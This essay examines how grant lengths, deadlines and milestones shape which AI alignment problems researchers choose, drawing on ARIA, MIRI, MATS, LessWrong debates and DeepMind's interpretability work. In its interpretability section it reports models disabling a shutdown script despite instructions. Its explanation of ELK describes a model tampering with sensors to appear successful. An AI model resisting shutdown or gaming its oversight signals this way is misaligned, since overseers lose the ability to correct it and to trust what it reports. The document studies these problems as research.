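A funder who accepts dead ends has to tell whether a researcher tried and failed or did little work, which is the problem of hidden effort in Gross and Bergstrom's model. A record of what the researcher tried would help. Setting criteria in advance for dropping an approach would also help, because it makes it harder to abandon one that is merely tedious or to continue a favourite that isn't working.

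ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the £18 million award, included both kinds of milestone. By September 2026, the programme's theorists were to deliver the full specification of a mathematical language for describing systems and proving things about them, so that other teams could build the software. By July 2026, ARIA was to narrow the programme's practical applications to between two and four areas. ARIA also encouraged applicants for the machine learning award to list many research directions, "knowing that you will want to drop most of them".

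The September date would push a theorist to settle on definitions. If the theorist found in June that the language could not yet describe a physical system controlled by a neural network, the easiest way to meet the deadline would be to leave such systems out. This is scoping if the specification records the gap, and the software teams can start on time, but it becomes problem substitution if people later treat the language as fully general. A decision milestone might instead require the theorist to determine by June whether one language can cover all the intended systems, and a proof that it cannot would count as success.

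ARIA wanted experimenters on the machine learning side to measure progress numerically, against a baseline from off-the-shelf tools. An experimenter who has to show a higher score by a fixed date will tend to choose the method that raises it soonest. With a decision milestone, the experimenter could spend three months trying small versions of six methods and then drop four. Decision milestones suit experimenters better than theorists, because a few weeks of tests may be enough to rank six methods, but it may be hard to tell from half a proof whether the other half is possible. A theorist with the better idea could therefore look less promising at an early review.

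Who decides to drop a direction also matters, because researchers who drop one of their own can keep their funding, but a team could lose its funding if ARIA dropped its application area. Each team would therefore have a reason to build an impressive demonstration before July, much as if ARIA had asked for a result.

### How ARIA stopped a line of work

ARIA meant the £18 million for a non-profit organisation that would adapt the most capable AI models to produce systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page for applicants, the agency first funded up to five teams to spend 3.5 months developing full proposals. Teams without this funding could also compete. Applications ran to as many as 50 pages, and applicants had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award.

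ARIA cancelled the competition without choosing a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), ARIA programme director David Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Around the time applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", which Dalrymple had not realised was an option.

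ARIA had asked applicants to predict how their measures of progress would change over two years, taking general improvements in AI into account. A team could have met every target and still added little if general-purpose models had reached the same scores by then.

ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of projects on physical applications, according to the updates in its *Safeguarded AI*. It let existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. The teams building the theory and tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives when Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director. In May 2026, Ammann reported in a revised programme plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA was moving the £18 million to the theory and tools. She also wrote that international agreement to release powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had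 become less likely to come in time.

The applicants do not seem to have responded publicly, so the only reasons on record for the cancellation are ARIA's. Applicants could say whether their proposals contained ideas that general-purpose models were unlikely to supply, how the cancellation affected them, and what they worked on afterwards. ARIA had paid the Phase 1 teams to write their proposals, but anyone who entered the open competition without that money may have done a lot of unpaid work.

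ARIA stopped this work because its purpose had weakened, before any team could have missed a milestone. The money then went to an area that Ammann describes as making long-horizon technical bets. This is weak evidence that reviews drive out slow research. However, ARIA also shifted its applications from areas such as energy grids toward cybersecurity, and one of Dalrymple's reasons was that feedback loops are much faster in information technology. ARIA also considers the need in cybersecurity more urgent, so it is hard to tell how much the faster feedback mattered. Teams funded under its current cybersecurity call will work in eight-week sprints.

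### Why funders prefer short terms and grantees object

The simplest argument for short grants is that they leave money for more projects. The Alignment Project's first round funded 60 projects at an average of about £450,000 each. If each grant had lasted twice as long at the same yearly cost, the same money would have supported about 30.

Funders also find it hard to judge projects early. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to bring little or no return and a few large successes to make up for the rest. A departing manager writes in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grantmakers rarely have "deep" models of any area without many years of experience, which makes it hard for them to believe strongly in overlooked ideas. Such funders can make many small grants and give more money to the projects that go well. But a funder who lacks the expertise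 to choose a project may also be unable to recognise partial progress after six months. Papers and working software are easier to assess, so grantees have a reason to produce them.

ARIA's cancelled award shows how quickly plans can become outdated. The call was five months old when ARIA announced the change. If ARIA had already signed a five-year contract for a fixed plan, it might have kept paying for work it no longer thought it needed. A long grant that lets the team change its plan would reduce this risk.

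Grantees who want no gap in funding have to apply for their next grant before the current one ends, which leaves them less time to get a result. AISI planned to announce its decisions up to ten weeks after the application deadline, so a researcher with six months of funding would have to apply by week 16. For a problem that takes three years on average, the chance of a result by then is about 10%, compared with 15% over the full six months. A researcher with a year of funding would have to apply by week 42, with a 24% chance of a result by then.

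Hiring can also use up part of the grant period. One applicant told AISI that starting within two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit anyone, so any delay would take time from the project. AISI replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timelines. It would also pay PhD students for work on a project, but it did not intend the grants to cover a full four-year PhD.

Even a grantee who plans well may find that the next funding round does not open. The UK government announced the first Alignment Project awards on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for another round would open that summer. AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A grantee who had counted on applying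 again would have to approach a new funder, who would not have followed the project and might rely more on finished results.

MATS had modelled its research plan on applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which later closed with applications still pending. The fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects. With permission, it also shared applications with a new platform where several funders pool their judgements. EA Funds warns that people who cannot get money in time may choose safer options, such as a PhD or a secure job that could do less good. If gaps between grants mostly affect people with slow projects, those gaps would add to the selection that Wentworth describes.

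Funders have documented many of their grant terms, but the effect of those terms on grantees' choice of problems is still an inference. Nobody seems to have compared what AI safety grantees first proposed with what they delivered, or followed rejected applicants. Other sciences have better evidence on grant length and renewal, including a survey experiment and studies of the US National Institutes of Health.

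EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why, with the first due before the end of 2026. If it also reported how often people whose first project failed received a second grant, researchers could see whether its tolerance of failure extends to renewals.

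## What alignment researchers say about easy and hard problems

In December 2024 John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, published *The Field of AI Alignment* on the forum LessWrong, which set off a long argument about why alignment researchers work on the problems they do. It opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Critics of the field use "streetlighting" to mean choosing problems because they are easy, and Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers do it.

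Wentworth takes that diagnosis as given and links to older posts, because a full argument would run to hundreds of pages. In the post, he tries to explain how a field of people who care about a hard problem could end up working on easy ones.

### Alice and Bob

Wentworth's main explanation is a story about two newcomers who join a programme such as MATS or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and Bob works on debate. Both are ideas for supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisors.

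ELK is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check. For example, developers might have a model run a building's security and reward it for what the cameras show. If the model tampers with the cameras, it looks just as good to them as if it had stopped the thieves. The model may well know the difference, and the developers want a way to learn it from the model. In *How Various Plans Miss The Hard Bits Of The Alignment Challenge*, one of the posts Wentworth links to, Nate Soares describes a plan to train a second system alongside a model, so that it can warn people as soon as the model begins to contemplate deception. Soares objects that the model might suddenly become far more capable and start using concepts that the second system cannot decode.

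In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Researchers hope the judge can recognise a flaw when one model points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone.

In an example from *The Field of AI Alignment*, Alice works on ELK for a few months, comes to understand much better why it is hard, realises she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress. Wentworth says that Bob has not moved any important problem closer to a solution. But it is very hard to measure how much Bob's work helps humanity survive, and easy to see that he is producing something, so he carries on and funders keep funding him. If this happens across the field, most of the people left will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable.

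Nobody in this story picks an easier question to meet a deadline, and Wentworth's second explanation, for people who do retreat to easier problems, doesn't involve a deadline either. Carol, who also takes up ELK, notices that a model able to tamper with its sensors could make problems undetectable, which would ruin both trial and error and the training signal. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she thinks about the real core of ELK. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start, and she flinches back to something easier.

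According to Wentworth, a researcher who works on an easier version of the problem comes up with her reasons afterwards, if she gives any. She may introduce a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible to solve without it. She may also say that the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that her work is meant for near-term AI, which will help with the rest. Most often she does not think about it at all, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

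| What happens | Would a longer grant help? |
|---|---|
| Alice sees that she has no traction and leaves | Only if she would have found some later |
| Alice keeps trying until she burns out | Perhaps, if having nothing to show was part of the strain |
| Funders see no results from Alice and stop paying | Yes, if they also wait longer before judging her |
| Carol turns away from the hard question within seconds | No |

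A tenured professor could flinch as easily as a fellow. Flinching is also hard to test for. Wentworth holds that people who flinch always find a rationalisation, and find another if someone argues them out of the first. Some of Carol's reasons are also what an honest researcher would say when scoping a project. Whether she flinched might become clear only later, depending on whether she ever goes back to the part she left out.

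One commenter doubted that people flinch from hard problems, because researchers who point out new difficulties tend to earn respect for it. Someone replied that five years earlier people had said openly that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would therefore work on something vaguely related that might get funding. This supports a different mechanism from the one in Carol's story, because these people had looked at the hard problems and decided that working on them wasn't practical.

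### Better people or more time

Wentworth proposes recruiting different people rather than lengthening grants. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to make progress right away, so they aren't tempted to avoid those parts, and they produce enough to avoid being weeded out. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and thinks they should form a community mostly separate from the present one. On this view, the years of technical study before someone starts on alignment matter more than the length of their grants.

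The commenter aysja thought the scarce skill was mainly a willingness to stay confused, and pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. If the comparison is right, career time pressure matters a great deal, because a funder would have trouble telling a future Darwin from someone who is making no progress. Another commenter raised this problem and admitted to having no solution.

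### Whether the easy problems are the wrong ones

*The Field of AI Alignment* grants, in a parenthesis, that the easy problems may be the right ones to focus on. Selection would fill the field with easy work whether or not they are. It does harm only if they are the wrong problems, which Wentworth assumes.

One reviewer of the post answered that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. A commenter defended the drunk, who might find his keys if they happen to be in the light. Unlike the drunk, who knows he dropped his keys in the park, alignment researchers do not agree on which problems they need to solve. Another commenter noted that theorists' lists of the core hard problems all differ, and that Paul Christiano once wrote 27 points of disagreement with the list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early theorist of AI risk. Someone who sticks stubbornly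 to a hard problem may therefore spend years on an irrelevant or hopeless one. This commenter guessed that such stubbornness had historically been as big a problem in alignment as streetlighting.

Even Wentworth's own example, Alice's work on ELK, is open to this objection. Wentworth cites a post by Soares for his diagnosis, but in that post Soares criticises the ELK plan. Soares judges each plan by whether it deals with one danger, that a system's abilities will suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. By that standard, the ELK plan mostly assumes the hard problem away. Soares thinks that Wentworth's own research, on whether different minds form concepts in a common format, does aim at the hard problem, but doubts that it will work. He also warns that his post probably misrepresents other people's plans in important ways.

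Another commenter called Wentworth's verdict on ELK and debate massively overconfident. Theorists can sometimes prove that a whole class of solutions must fail, but nobody has done so for ELK or debate. The known objections concern the worst case, and a combination of imperfect methods might still be good enough. The commenter suspected that people often give up on trial and error at the first apparent obstacle.

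If this is right, Bob may deserve his renewal, and Alice may have left too early. Wentworth says she was correct to think, after a few months, that she had no traction. But if she needed another year, the field lost someone who might have solved part of a hard problem, and the short grant did more damage than the story suggests. A funder looking at two reports after six months has to guess which of the two had real prospects, whereas Wentworth can simply tell his readers.

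Both sides also appeal to the speed of AI development. One commenter argues that anyone who expects very powerful AI within about five years should work within current machine learning, because developers will not adopt a new paradigm quickly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a theorist who shares much of Wentworth's view, accepts that the field as it was in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by streetlighting collectively and repeatedly. But he thinks this would take a really long time, and that alignment has a "cruel deadline". The two disagree about how fast easy results add up, which nobody has measured.

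### Leo Gao's comparison with language models

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, agreed that most "prosaic" alignment work, meaning work on roughly the kinds of models that exist now, is basically streetlighting. But he thought Wentworth was wrong to conclude that the entire field had gone astray. Gao recalled the language researchers who used to insist that neural networks were learning syntax without meaning, and that making them bigger was therefore no progress toward real understanding. Their position became harder to defend as the models improved, an example of how work that looks superficial can turn out to be a large part of the answer.

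The comparison benefits from hindsight, since Gao picked a superficial-looking approach that succeeded. People who worked on language models could also watch them improve at tasks that anyone can check. Researchers don't yet have a similar signal for whether a method will control a much more capable system.

Wentworth replied that he could accept a field in which 90% of the work is poor, but that in alignment even the most successful work, the kind that spreads and attracts imitators, is poor. Gao answered that the same had long been true of language models. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale when it first came out. By this account, a field can admire the wrong papers for years and still make progress, as long as someone keeps funding the right ones. OpenAI could pay for its unpopular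 work out of its own budget, but a fellow whose next grant depends on reviewers' opinions doesn't have that protection.

Wentworth also proposed a test for whether an easier piece of work is progress on the hard problem. The work should be general enough to stay relevant after researchers have solved the rest of the problem and several other things have changed unpredictably. If Bob shows that debate helps a judge catch errors by today's models, the finding passes only if it still holds when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. Li and colleagues' project on whether models recognise tests would partly pass, because later teams could reuse its measurement method, although its scores are for twelve models that developers will soon replace.

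This is a sensible test, but people have to apply it before they know the answer. Gao pointed out that when GPT-2 could write a passable article about unicorns, it was unclear whether this was a first step toward general intelligence or just an amusement. He thinks interpretability is in that position now. Wentworth nearly agreed. He said that he does not count interpretability as prosaic alignment, and that most of it is poor but the pressures on it are not too bad. He added that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

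### Who joins the field, and what they work on

Wentworth blames recruitment for the shortage of people who can make progress on hard problems. He thinks most newcomers came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and describes them as fairly standard science and engineering undergraduates. A commenter giving MATS's side called this quite wrong, saying that only about 20% of the fellows in roughly its last four programmes were undergraduates and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. The commenter also said that student groups were its sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

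These figures weaken the account of recruitment, although MATS is only one way into the field. They do little to weaken the story of Alice and Bob, because a 35-year-old engineer on a six-month grant also needs something to show at the end of it.

Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) once supported, suggested another cause. In her account, MIRI pioneered the theoretical approach to alignment and then essentially declared defeat, which led many people to conclude that anything similar was doomed. This could have pushed newcomers toward more tractable problems even if they had long grants.

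Nobody in the discussion had good figures for how many researchers are streetlighting. One commenter had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority did tractable and comfortable things. Another suggested that more than 90% of the money for preventing an AI catastrophe goes to people who do not seriously claim that their research would help, but marked the number as needing a citation. Someone else replied that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew did claim to be working on the big problem, and that about 90% of them were doing work that looked good by that standard. This person was speaking about organisations such as Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, and accepted that academia or MATS might be very different. The commenters were describing their own circles and disagreed about what counts as helping, so averaging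 their numbers would be pointless.

Most of these people were also defending their own kind of work. Wentworth does theory and wants more of it, while Gao studies interpretability and thinks it may be the part that lasts. Statements against the speaker's interest are therefore more informative. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, for example, believes that theoretical research is neglected and helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth holds up as a model. He still called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly and defended research on debate as vitally important.

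### The reviews a year later

LessWrong's users reassess old posts in an annual review. *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* asked for more thorough reviews of the leading posts, especially critical reviews. *Voting results for the 2024 review* reports that 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

Three reviews of *The Field of AI Alignment* differ sharply. One, apparently by Thomas Kwa, gave it −4 points and described 80% of it as someone who likes physics-style approaches complaining that other researchers have different taste. But the reviewer agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem and that AI companies have a real incentive to think alignment is easy. Wentworth had illustrated that incentive with a chief executive who wants to win the race to build general AI and also needs a safety strategy. The executive chooses between two respected theorists and endorses the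 one whose ideas could loosely be read as permitting the race. A company that chooses its research this way would favour convenient problems even if all its staff had permanent jobs.

A shorter review dismissed the post as armchair psychology about the author's opponents. The third reviewer gave the post +4 and found its account of flinching insightful, but objected to treating alignment as a field that exists to solve one given problem. This reviewer thinks people with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity. Problem substitution is hard to define for such researchers, who may have no original question to replace. A ten-week deadline could still hurt them, because curiosity tends to lead them away from the plan.

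### Accounts of changing course

The most direct accounts of career time pressure come from a few people who described their own choices. One wrote that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should. They had stopped doing so over the previous six months and were much happier, and would have stopped sooner if short grants had not made visible progress important. They still recommended having one good paper, because it makes later applications easier. They thought hard problems require a depth of understanding that a problem small enough to finish during MATS might not.

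This first-hand account describes the effect that critics of short grants predict, and it concerns the choice of work as well as its pace, but it is one person's memory of their own motives. Another commenter had spent several months at a time on the hard version of the problem, isolated and without funding, and had burned out after each attempt. Longer grants would not help someone who cannot get a first one. The commenter felt that funders had failed them, but admitted that simple fixes to the funding system could attract grifters.

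More senior people have given different reasons for changing direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team blamed the way it had measured progress, and Dalrymple at ARIA cited the rapid improvement of general-purpose models. Neither reason has much to do with finding another job, though people at well-funded institutions are also the least likely to have worried about that.

A physics PhD student in the thread wanted to work on alignment but had found only one way in, applying to MATS, and feared that this would lead to streetlight research. Benson-Tilsen agreed. He said that a MATS fellow would soon be busy with extension and grant applications, whereas $30,000 a year might let them think about the problem from scratch. A defender of MATS replied that good mentors and critical peers are incredibly valuable to a new researcher, but agreed that fellows should not have to write competitive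 grant applications so early. The defender wanted some fellows to have one or two years to explore "without 6-month grant timelines looming over them".

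## The case that deadlines and deliverables discipline vague research

In much of alignment research nobody can check the answer, so a researcher can build on an early mistake for months, and a fellow with two years free of grant deadlines could do so for the whole two years. People who favor short deadlines think a due date guards against this. Someone who has to deliver a result by March needs to define the question, choose a test and decide when to stop. Writing for outsiders also exposes gaps that close colleagues no longer notice.

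Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the rest. The whole argument then has a 36% chance of being right. A researcher who checks it only at the end, and starts again whenever it fails, will work through about 56 steps on average to get a sound argument. A researcher who checks after every five steps, and redoes only those five if they contain a mistake, will need about 26.

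This assumes that checks take no time or effort and never miss an error. The saving comes entirely from the checks, so a deadline helps only if it leads to a check that would otherwise have happened later or not at all.

### Starting with the step most likely to fail

Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, writes that he used to do the easy parts of a project first. He would then reach the hard part, hit an obstacle that made the plan unworkable, and find that most of the finished work was useless. He now starts with the tasks from which he can learn the most, per hour of work, about whether the project can succeed.

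Suppose a fellow has ten weeks to build a detector that shows when a model has recognised a test. The detector matters only if models act differently when they recognise one. There is a 50% chance that they do, and checking this on a few handwritten tasks takes two weeks. Building the detector takes eight weeks and has a 90% chance of success.

If the fellow builds first, the project takes 9.8 weeks on average, because a failed build saves only the two-week check. If the fellow checks first, it takes six weeks on average, because half the time the check shows there is no reason to build the detector. Checking first also leaves eight weeks for another question if recognition makes no difference, whereas a fellow who builds first learns this in week ten, with a finished detector and a strong temptation to publish it anyway.

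For projects with many parts, Steinhardt ranks each part by −ln(p)/t, where p is its chance of success and t is the time it takes. The behaviour check scores 0.35 per week and the detector 0.013. The formula assumes that a failure can appear at any point during a task, whereas the calculation above assumes that it appears only at the end, so the two can rank tasks differently. Given a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance, the calculation above puts the short task first, while the formula ranks the long one slightly higher.

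Someone who follows this advice starts with the part that a person drawn to easy problems would put off. Steinhardt also argues that ruling ideas out quickly lets researchers try ones that will probably fail. After making little progress for over a year, he began finishing a project about every four months, though he says other changes contributed. This is one person's record, and switching to easier projects would also have increased the number he finished.

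Before he gives up on an idea, he looks for the reason an experiment failed and asks whether other versions would fail for the same reason, since the experiment may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry out the idea. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied fell well short of this high standard, dropping their most ambitious targets within ten hours.

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan urged newcomers to AI safety to make contact with reality as soon as possible. Chan meant running an experiment that could show an idea was wrong, or making the idea precise enough to prove something new about it. Chan did not consider writing code or inventing a formalism enough by itself.

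Chan's examples include a project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to represent their own uncertainty. The project came to nothing after several months. An engineer there later found that many of these methods, including the one Chan's project used, often failed on simple artificial distributions with four dimensions. Chan thinks that a few toy problems at the start would have saved much of the effort. (One reader warned about the opposite error, since methods that work on toy problems often fail on real ones.)

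By 2024, Chan no longer actively recommended the advice, partly because the field had become much more experimental. One reason for that shift was that Anthropic had become a central employer, and junior researchers knew they needed to produce machine learning results quickly to get hired there. Advice that had corrected vague projects in 2022 could therefore encourage people to do the quick work that hiring already rewarded.

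### Two weeks to find signs of life

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, asks how he could find out as fast as possible that any given research direction is doomed. In *My Research Process* (2025), he recommends getting results soon after thinking of an experiment and reviewing every week whether the current work is still the best use of time. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough.

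Nanda does not ask for quick publications. He warns that haste introduces bugs and that researchers need time to think without feeling they must constantly produce results. *How I Think About My Research Process*, another 2025 post by Nanda, describes an exploratory stage whose only aim is to gain information, because people often begin without knowing the right question. It would be too early for a funder to demand a hypothesis and a schedule at that stage.

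His team at Google DeepMind has turned this advice into working rules. In its post on pragmatic interpretability, the team recommends that researchers set a time limit before they start exploring, and it aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. When the time is up, they try to show that what they have learned helps with a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward the real goal. If they find no such task, they may extend the period once, with another limit.

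The limit applies to an approach, so a researcher can keep working on a hard question by spending two weeks on one approach and the next two on another. The team also allows more time in areas where experiments are slow, such as designing new kinds of model.

One of its own investigations shows how quickly a test can correct an alarming interpretation. While working through a list of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when its instructions said to allow the shutdown. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They did not need the more demanding methods that examine a model's internals. The explanation did not cover every model, since Palisade, a group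 that studies AI risks, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that strict time limits may prevent some of them, though its members disagree about how much this matters. They defend the limits because, in their experience, many interpretability researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. A five-person team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey explores more freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind's team considers it unusually successful, so good researchers disagree about how early to use such tasks.

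### Writing for outsiders

Colleagues who share a researcher's assumptions may miss the same errors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (December 2025) argues that the field's ideas get too little scrutiny because its members train, find funding and publish within a small community, and often live together. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they barely engage with mainstream conferences. Other researchers warn that work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the failures of ape-language research 50 years ago, because people who expect dangerous behaviour may read too much into what they see.

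Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that some researchers resist writing up their work because they expect human-level AI to take off within two years and may think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

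Hobbhahn complains about waiting for a decision, but researchers can avoid the wait by posting a draft and asking a critic outside their circle to read it. Hilton's point is harder to answer because writing takes time wherever the work appears. But a researcher with only two years also has little time to spend on a mistake an outsider would have spotted.

MIRI has described both benefits and drawbacks of writing up research for others. One of its best-known results is logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) says that writing the paper made its authors less confused. He also announces that MIRI will keep most of its new research private by default. He thought that explaining half-formed ideas took too much time and that some ideas might help others build dangerous AI. Researchers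 had also reported thinking more freely at retreats where they knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outside scientists. He apologised for his academic papers, which he thought did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about. He knew of no AI venue that would accept a paper whose main result was that its authors were now less confused. An author who writes to get a paper accepted may cover up a gap in understanding that trying to explain the work clearly could have exposed.

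### MIRI without a publication clock

MIRI did not depend on conference papers, so it is a useful case for judging what happens without that pressure. MIRI says it began to focus in 2013 on agent foundations, a mathematical attempt to understand systems that have to reason about themselves and about a world larger than they are. Soares calls the aim "deconfusion", which means making people able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense.

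In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new, more practical research. It looked for an alternative to modern AI training methods, with foundations people could understand well enough to align, and built software to test its intuitions. In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody there expected this research to die soon. A year later MIRI still saw steady progress but found the concrete results disappointing. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed".

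That verdict covered the work begun in 2017. MIRI continued to work on agent foundations, and the same update highlighted two new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents. Vanessa Kosoy says many people took the announcement as proof that theory in general was doomed, but it did not show that. MIRI later put policy and communications ahead of research because it had become more pessimistic about technical work producing results in time.

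The story somewhat supports the case for discipline. For about three years, able people worked on an idea, had to judge their progress mostly by abstract argument, and kept most of the work from outside critics. They might have stopped a year sooner if they had named, in 2018, a result they expected by the end of 2019.

But no funder or conference made MIRI stop. It had received more than $6 million in donations that year and did not hold its usual winter fundraiser. MIRI credited a change in working conditions during the pandemic, when groups of researchers moved to the countryside to live and work together. They noticed shorter feedback cycles and more experiments on questions that could change their plans. The biggest change that followed was the decision to abandon the 2017 directions. The deadline Soares mentioned was the arrival of very powerful AI, and he thought the work was moving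 too slowly to matter by then.

Soares could not say whether the project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. By Steinhardt's standard, MIRI had stopped without ruling the idea out, and some staff kept trying to rescue it. Outsiders cannot judge whether MIRI was right to stop, because the technical details are private.

### A test that changed a team's plans

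The work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team on sparse autoencoders is easier to judge because the team published both its early enthusiasm and its later doubts. In April 2024, the team said its two main goals were to make these tools work on larger models and to study their basic science. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented a design that scored better on the measure the team then used.

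In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team reported a test of whether the tools were useful. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with something as hard as detecting deception, the tools should already help people do something that simpler methods could not. They chose to detect prompts from users who wanted help causing harm, some of which used jailbreaks. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on nearly 4,000 more from other datasets, including some with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

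The rival method, a linear probe, read the model's activity directly instead of using the parts that the autoencoder found. It was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used only one of the autoencoder's parts could not fit even its training examples. One that used about 20 parts did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to have an advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The tools did help the team find flaws in its data, such as brackets at the end of prompts that revealed which dataset they came from.

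The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test what it seemed to test. He argued that even if the tools split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, a detector limited to a few of those concepts might not cope better with unfamiliar prompts. Nanda replied that the decision also rested on several failed applications and other known flaws. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) also found that the tools did not consistently beat simple methods.

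Here a test clearly changed what the team worked on, but a publication deadline does not seem to have prompted the test. The team had already met the NeurIPS deadline with a paper about a measure it later found hard to interpret. It then decided the negative results were not a good fit for a paper and posted them online. A count of conference papers would include the first piece of work but not the second, which did more to change the team's plans.

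### What a due date adds to a test

Researchers often put off tests they know they should run. Chan delayed one project's experiments by a month and a half because the details were tedious. A reader of Chan's advice had several times postponed an experiment for days or weeks, then finished it in one to three hours and learned a lot. A fixed date can help. Google DeepMind's team suggests setting one and meeting someone outside the project that day, so that researchers decide to continue instead of drifting on.

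The team's two-week review is a decision milestone, so a researcher can report a dead end and keep their job. A fellow who needs a finished paper for an extension application has a reason to avoid any test that might leave them with nothing to submit. Neither of these histories can separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the test, but experiments that set deadlines at random can help.

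### What nobody can check in time

A deadline can discipline only the parts of a question that someone can check before the deadline. Suppose a method for controlling AI has to work on both today's models and much more capable ones, and a researcher gives it an independent 50% chance of each. The chance that it does both is 25%. A successful test on today's models raises this to 50%, but 20 more successes of the same kind don't raise it further. At every fortnightly review, the researcher will have results to report only about today's models. The easiest way to keep making progress is to stop working on the more capable models, which would be problem substitution.

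The top commenter on Google DeepMind's post goes further, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and that a ten-year horizon would have hindered them. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both may be right, since a few discoveries can matter more than most of the rest combined.

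Early tests can also reject good ideas. Suppose that ten of 100 ideas are sound, and that a two-week test passes half of the sound ones and a tenth of the others. Fourteen ideas will pass, five of them sound, so the test raises the share of sound ideas from 10% to 36%. A researcher with plenty of ideas should accept the loss of the other five sound ones. But if sound ideas take a year to look any different from unsound ones, the test will pass a tenth of each. The share of sound ideas will still be 10%, and the researcher will have spent nearly four years on the tests.

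The same rule is stricter for a fellow on a ten-week programme, who, unlike Google DeepMind's team, cannot lengthen the trial when feedback is slow.

### When a proxy deliverable helps

A proxy deliverable is most useful when a researcher has written down how it connects to the original question, as MATS's research plan asked fellows to do. Smith and colleagues stated the connection clearly, and Marks objected to that connection. If they had heard the objection first, they might have chosen a task whose result would be harder to dispute.

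The work also needs a possible result that would show the proxy doesn't track what it stands for. In the earlier ten-week project, finding that models are bad at recognising tests wouldn't show whether recognition changes their behaviour. The fellow would have to find models that recognise tests and behave the same anyway, so some of the ten weeks should go to looking for them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports evidence of this kind for sparse autoencoders. Newer designs rebuilt a model's activity more accurately, but the post warns that this accuracy may be a poor guide to how well the tools do on tasks people care about.

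Finally, someone has to act on the answer, so the fellow and the mentor could agree in the first week to drop the detector and choose another question if recognition does not affect behaviour. The agreement means little if the extension depends on a finished detector, because the fellow will then want to finish it whatever the check shows. A programme could prevent this by giving a well-supported decision to stop the same weight as a paper.

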